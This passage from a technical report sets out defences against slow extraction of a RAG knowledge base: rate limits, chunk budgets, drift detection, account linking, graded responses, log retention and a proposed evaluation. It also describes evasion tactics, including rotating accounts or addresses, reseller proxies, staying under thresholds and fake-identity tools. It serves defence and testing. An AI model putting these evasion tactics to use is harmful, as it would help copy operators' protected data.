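A limit for the whole organisation avoids the accusation, but its size is hard to choose. A joint budget of 500 chunks leaves each engineer only 25 if they read different material, while 500 chunks per engineer would let the firm retrieve the entire collection. A joint budget of 2,000 limits the firm to 20% of the collection and leaves each engineer at least 100, since a chunk that several of them read counts only once.

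Resellers make it even harder to tie queries to one actor. Anthropic found that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. According to Infobae, Moonshot secretly forwarded some of its own customers' requests to Claude. A competitor could do the same to a RAG service by forwarding its customers' support questions and keeping the answers. The questions would involve real faults and natural follow-ups, so detectors would have little to flag. Extraction would be slower, though, because coverage would grow only as fast as the competitor's customers raised new problems.

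### Staff logins, paid accounts and anonymous visitors

How effective the three defences remain depends mostly on how hard it is for an attacker to get another identity. The comparison below is inferred from the calculations above, since nobody appears to have measured it.

| | Internal assistant with staff logins | Paid API with verified customers | Anonymous public chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator counts as a client | Employee | Paying organisation | Browser cookie or internet address |
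| How an attacker gets more identities | Recruits colleagues or steals logins | Sets up more paying customers or uses a reseller | Clears cookies and changes address |
| Rate limits and chunk budgets | Reliable | Useful if they apply to the organisation | Stop only casual copying |
| Query-set and drift detection | Full history for each person | Useful after linking accounts | Very little history |
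| Changes to every answer | Effective | Effective | Effective |

An internal assistant is the easiest to protect because the employer already gives each person one login. But in a company with 200 employees, for example, the operator has few heavy users from whom to learn what is normal. A false positive rate of 1% would flag only about two people, though, and a manager could ask them what they are working on.

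On a paid API, the operator should apply limits to the paying organisation rather than to each API key, since a customer can create keys at will. It should also expect many people to share one account. NSA, CISA and FBI describe distillers who bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams, and they recommend comparing each subscription with its usage. They also advise subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, but report that distillers check the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

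If a chatbot's users are anonymous, none of the three defences is reliable against a determined attacker. Checking inputs for extraction commands, shortening answers and retrieving fewer passages per query (a smaller K) still work, because they don't require identifying the client. A cap on the service's total traffic would also limit extraction, but the attacker could use it up and lock out everyone else.

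The operator of an anonymous service could still count the distinct chunks retrieved across the whole service. Suppose visitors normally retrieve 6,000 of the 10,000 chunks in a month. An extractor who covers 70% of the collection evenly would retrieve about 2,800 of the remaining 4,000, however many identities they used, raising the monthly total from 6,000 to about 8,800. This increase would not identify the attacker, and a software release could cause a similar one, but the operator could respond by temporarily restricting answers for everyone. The method appears to be untested, and it would miss an extractor who spreads the work over a year.

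### What linking costs honest customers

Stricter sign-up checks mainly affect newcomers. NSA, CISA and FBI advise watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, but a customer who buys a support service during an outage will do the same. Giving new accounts a smaller allowance is gentler. At 10 queries a day instead of 100, the attacker with 20 accounts would need almost nine days instead of less than one, but an honest newcomer would run out after the tenth question.

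Limits based on IP addresses penalise people who share one. Universities, large offices and mobile networks can put hundreds of users behind a single address. If 300 students share a cap of 100 queries a day, each can ask one question every three days on average. An attacker can avoid the cap by renting access to many addresses.

Wrong links do the most harm when the operator punishes the whole group for one member's behaviour. If a single flag suspends every linked account, and the detector has a 1% false positive rate with independent errors, a team of 20 honest colleagues has an 18% chance of losing the service, compared with 1% for a customer who works alone. Running the detector once on the team's merged history avoids the added risk, but the operator then has to compare the team with others of similar size, and a service may have very few.

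## How an operator can combine the measures and test them

Security guidance already recommends rate limits, logging and anomaly detection for services built on language models. Most of it is meant to protect the operator's servers, budget and model, and little of it covers clients who copy a knowledge base by asking ordinary questions.

### What current guidance recommends

OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, maintains a list of ten risks for applications that use language models. Its entry *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* (2025) recommends quotas on requests from any one source and logging that can reveal unusual resource use. The entry's examples of theft involve copying a model. *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* (2025) covers RAG and recommends keeping detailed, unalterable logs of what the system retrieves. An operator needs such a log to count distinct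 chunks, but the entry doesn't recommend counting them.

OWASP (2026) published a new edition of the list in August. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's summary, unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and OWASP no longer considers it enough to limit the number of requests. The new edition adds controls on tokens and spending, because one crafted request can trigger very expensive computation. These controls would hardly affect slow extraction, which consists of many cheap requests. The entry on vectors and embeddings kept its scope and fell from eighth to ninth.

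The ranking now gives a quarter of its weight to 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and the rest to a vote by practitioners. These databases would probably contain few cases of slow extraction even if it were common, because it doesn't exploit a software fault and the victim may never notice it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a US research organisation's catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, gives more specific advice on query limits. Its July 2026 version recommends limits per user, API key, device or customer organisation, with short-term limits on bursts and longer-term quotas on total use. It also advises operators to watch for attackers who rotate accounts, distribute their requests or use stolen logins. A separate entry recommends looking for suspicious patterns across queries, but only to protect predictive models, such as image classifiers, from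 altered inputs. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* describes floods of otherwise normal questions as a way to overload a service or run up its costs.

Neither the 2025 OWASP entries nor the ATLAS entry on query limits cites evidence on RAG extraction. The OWASP references cover model theft, denial of service, poisoned documents and the recovery of text from embeddings, and the ATLAS entry has no references. An operator can use this guidance as a checklist, but has to work out its own thresholds.

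### A layered arrangement for a support assistant

Suppose a paid support assistant has 10,000 chunks, passes four to the language model per query, and serves 2,000 organisations. The operator treats each organisation as one client. Its past logs show that 5% of clients retrieve more than 200 new chunks in a month, 1% more than 400, and 0.1% more than 1,000. (All these figures are invented.)

For every query, the operator logs the time, the organisation, the individual login, the identifiers and scores of the chunks in the prompt, and whether the assistant declined to answer. It stores the query's text and embedding separately, so it can delete them sooner.

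| When | What the system checks | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval | Extraction commands; more than 100 queries today | Refuses the query |
| After retrieval | More than 1,000 new chunks this month | Answers only from chunks the client has retrieved before |
| Every night | More than 200 new chunks this month | Passes two chunks per query instead of four |
| Every night | More than 400 new chunks this month | Requires a new login and alerts a reviewer |
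| Every night | Semantic drift, spread across topics, timing, failed questions | Adds the scores to the reviewer's file |
| Every week | Combined totals for linked clients | Applies the same thresholds to the group, after review |

The caps on queries and chunks take effect at once because they require no judgement about the client. The scores for drift, spread and timing trigger nothing by themselves, since nobody has shown that they separate extractors from heavy users on a service like this one. The signals also overlap, because a trainee who reads the whole manual will, for that one reason, have a high novelty rate, high coverage and a wide spread. As with the signals that link accounts, an operator has to measure this overlap before treating agreement between signals as strong evidence.

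Suppose an extractor opens an account and asks 80 questions a day, and 80% of the retrieved chunks are new to them. After the first day they have 256 chunks, and the nightly check halves the number of chunks each query retrieves. They now gain 128 chunks a day and reach 512 on the third day, which alerts the reviewer. If the reviewer takes two days to suspend the account, the extractor will have 768 chunks by then, or 7.7% of the collection. If nobody acts on the alert, the chunk budget stops them on the seventh day at 10% of the collection, at least until the next month.

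Checking every night instead of after every query can let an attacker take up to 400 more chunks, the most a client can retrieve in a day, but it makes it hard for the attacker to work out which question crossed the threshold. An attacker who stays below 200 new chunks a month triggers no response, but needs 35 months to cover 70% of the collection.

### Graded responses and their cost to honest customers

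Delaying each answer does little against a patient attacker, though it may seem the gentlest response. A 30-second delay adds less than 15 hours to an attack of 1,750 queries, while an engineer who asks 20 questions a day loses ten minutes daily. Lowering the daily cap from 100 queries to 20 works better because it extends the same attack from 17.5 days to 87.5, and the engineer would reach the cap only during an outage.

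Passing two chunks to the model instead of four doubles the minimum number of queries an attacker needs, but an honest customer may miss something useful in the other two. The customer can't see that anything is missing, so the operator should tell them that answers are shorter than usual and offer a way to request more.

An identity check takes an honest customer a few minutes, and it helps most when someone else has hijacked the flagged client's account. MITRE describes attackers who steal a browser's session cookie, which lets them into a service without the password or the second login factor. Ending all sessions and requiring a new login shuts them out. Checks are weaker against someone who opened the account to extract data. A competitor can pass them with a real company and a real bank card. Criminals can buy ProKYC, a tool recorded in ATLAS that creates false identity documents and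 deepfake selfie videos to pass checks at financial services.

Human review takes staff time and reduces the customer's privacy, because the reviewer reads questions that may describe an outage or a security fault. The reviewer can also ask what the customer is working on. A firm that is moving to a new version of the software can say so and get a higher limit, although a prepared attacker can give the same explanation.

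Suspending a client stops extraction through that client, but it may leave an honest client without support during an outage. An operator that suspends clients therefore needs staff who can review appeals within hours.

A short calculation shows how much evidence each response requires. Let p be the probability that a flagged client is extracting, B the loss that the response prevents if so, and C its cost if the client is honest. The response is worthwhile when

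pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C / (B + C)

In the earlier example, where one client in 1,000 was extracting, Seq-Detect had a p of 0.24% at a false positive rate of 10%. The amounts in the table are illustrative.

| Response | Loss prevented (B) | Cost if honest (C) | Break-even p | Expected gain per flagged client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two chunks instead of four | $20,000 | $5 | 0.025% | $43 |
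| Identity check | $20,000 | $20 | 0.10% | $28 |
| Suspension | $100,000 | $2,000 | 2.0% | −$1,755 |

A flag from Seq-Detect justifies the two mild responses, but suspending the client would lose money. Suspension would be justified only if a flag multiplied the odds of extraction by about 20, and a Seq-Detect flag multiplies them by 2.4. A detector that caught 20% of extractors with a false positive rate of 1% would just reach that level.

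The result for the mild responses depends on the value of the archive. If B were a tenth as large, retrieving fewer chunks would roughly break even and the identity check would lose money. The calculation counts only the operator's losses. A customer who loses support during an outage may lose far more than the operator, and a fair operator would include the customer's loss in C. If C for suspension is $20,000, the break-even probability rises from 2% to 17%.

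### Storing query histories

The retention period determines how slow an attack the operator can detect. If the operator deletes chunk identifiers after 30 days, an extractor who retrieves 400 new chunks a month never appears to have more than 4% of the collection, even after a year.

The operator can keep records for a long time without storing much data. Coverage can be tracked with one bit per chunk for each client, set to 1 once the client has retrieved that chunk. This takes 1,250 bytes per client for 10,000 chunks, or 2.5 megabytes for all 2,000 clients. The record contains no text or times, though it still reveals which subjects a client has asked about.

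Query text and answers are much more sensitive. A bank's support questions can reveal which software it runs and which faults it hasn't fixed. OWASP warns that attackers can recover a significant amount of the original text from embeddings, so replacing the text with embeddings is not enough to protect it.

Stored answers create another problem, because together they form a partial copy of the knowledge base. If customers together retrieve 6,000 of the 10,000 chunks in a month, that month's answers may contain material from 60% of the collection. Someone who steals that log gets at once what a slow extractor would need months to collect.

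A reasonable schedule for this service would be to delete text, answers and embeddings after 30 days unless a review is open, delete timed chunk identifiers after six months, and keep the one-bit record for as long as the client has an account. OWASP's advice to keep unalterable logs seems to conflict with deletion, but the operator can make entries unalterable only until they expire, or encrypt each client's entries with a separate key and destroy the key when they expire.

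Data-protection duties differ between countries, so an operator should take legal advice before it begins monitoring. The advice should cover what to tell customers, how long the operator may keep each record, whether customers can obtain their own histories, and whether a person must confirm a suspension. An internal assistant's log needs particular care because it shows the employer what each employee has asked, perhaps including how to take sick leave or report a manager. The operator should use this log only for security and let only reviewers read it.

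### A test that could settle the dispute

Published experiments don't show whether a detector with chunk identifiers and long histories can tell extraction from honest heavy use. Of the 15 evaluation studies that Xu and colleagues reviewed, only one focuses on attacks whose effect accumulates across queries. They also found that researchers had tested few defences against attackers who knew how the defence worked.

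A better test would use at least six months of real client histories, including those of trainees, shared helpdesks and firms that are changing versions. Researchers would use the first three months to design the detector and choose its thresholds. They would then record the thresholds, and someone who didn't design the detector should apply them unchanged to the last three months, which should include a software release.

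Measuring a low false positive rate takes many clients. If 10 of 1,000 honest clients trigger an alarm, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 honest clients without a false alarm. Few services have that many heavy users, so several operators may have to run the same detector and pool their counts. They could publish only their results, without sharing any customer's questions.

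Some of the supposedly honest clients may be extractors. If one client in 1,000 is extracting, a sample of 3,000 contains about three, which is enough to distort a measured false-alarm rate of 0.1%. A reviewer should therefore investigate every alarm in the honest sample without knowing which version of the detector raised it.

The researchers would run IKEA, RAGCrawler and any newer attacks against a private copy of the service and record the chunks each query retrieved. They can reuse each recording by changing its timestamps and dividing its queries among accounts. Four speeds (a day, a week, a month and six months) and four account counts (1, 5, 20 and 100) give 16 versions of every attack. With 100 independent runs of an attack, a true positive rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. At the model costs Yao and colleagues report, 100 runs of RAGCrawler would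 cost at most about $53, plus the cost of the service's answers.

Recordings can test detection but not the graded responses, because a real attacker can change tactics or move to another account if the system starts to retrieve fewer chunks. To test those responses, the researchers have to run the attacks live.

Xu and colleagues recommend testing every control against an attacker who knows all of its non-secret details. Here, the attacker would know which signals the operator uses but not the exact thresholds, and could open trial accounts to try to find them. They might pad the attack with repeated questions, copy the mix of topics in ordinary traffic, or retrieve no more new chunks than a heavy user does. The test should also record how long such an attack takes, since delay has some value even if the attack goes undetected.

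The tests with several accounts also need honest groups for comparison, such as teams of colleagues who share a payment card and a network and who each ask about a different part of the same manual. If the detector flags most of these teams, its flags justify at most a mild response to a group of linked accounts.

Researchers should report results per client, at false positive rates of 1% and 0.1%, together with the coverage reached before the alarm. Suppose two detectors have the same false positive rate. The first catches 90% of extractors, but only after they have covered 60% of the collection, while the second catches 60% of them at 5% coverage. If extractors who escape detection reach 70%, the average loss is 61% of the collection with the first detector and 31% with the second. Comparing true positive rates alone would favour the first detector, despite its larger loss. Researchers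 should also include a plain count of distinct chunks in the comparison, since an operator has no reason to run a complicated detector that does no better.

Both sides should state in advance which results would change their minds. Supporters of monitoring might agree to abandon it for a given service if informed attackers can cover half the collection in a month while triggering no more alarms than honest heavy users. Those who prefer to change the answers might accept monitoring if, at a false positive rate of 1% or less, it stops most month-long attacks before they cover 10% of the collection. The researchers should run the test on at least one support assistant and one research tool, because monitoring could easily pass on the first and fail on the second.
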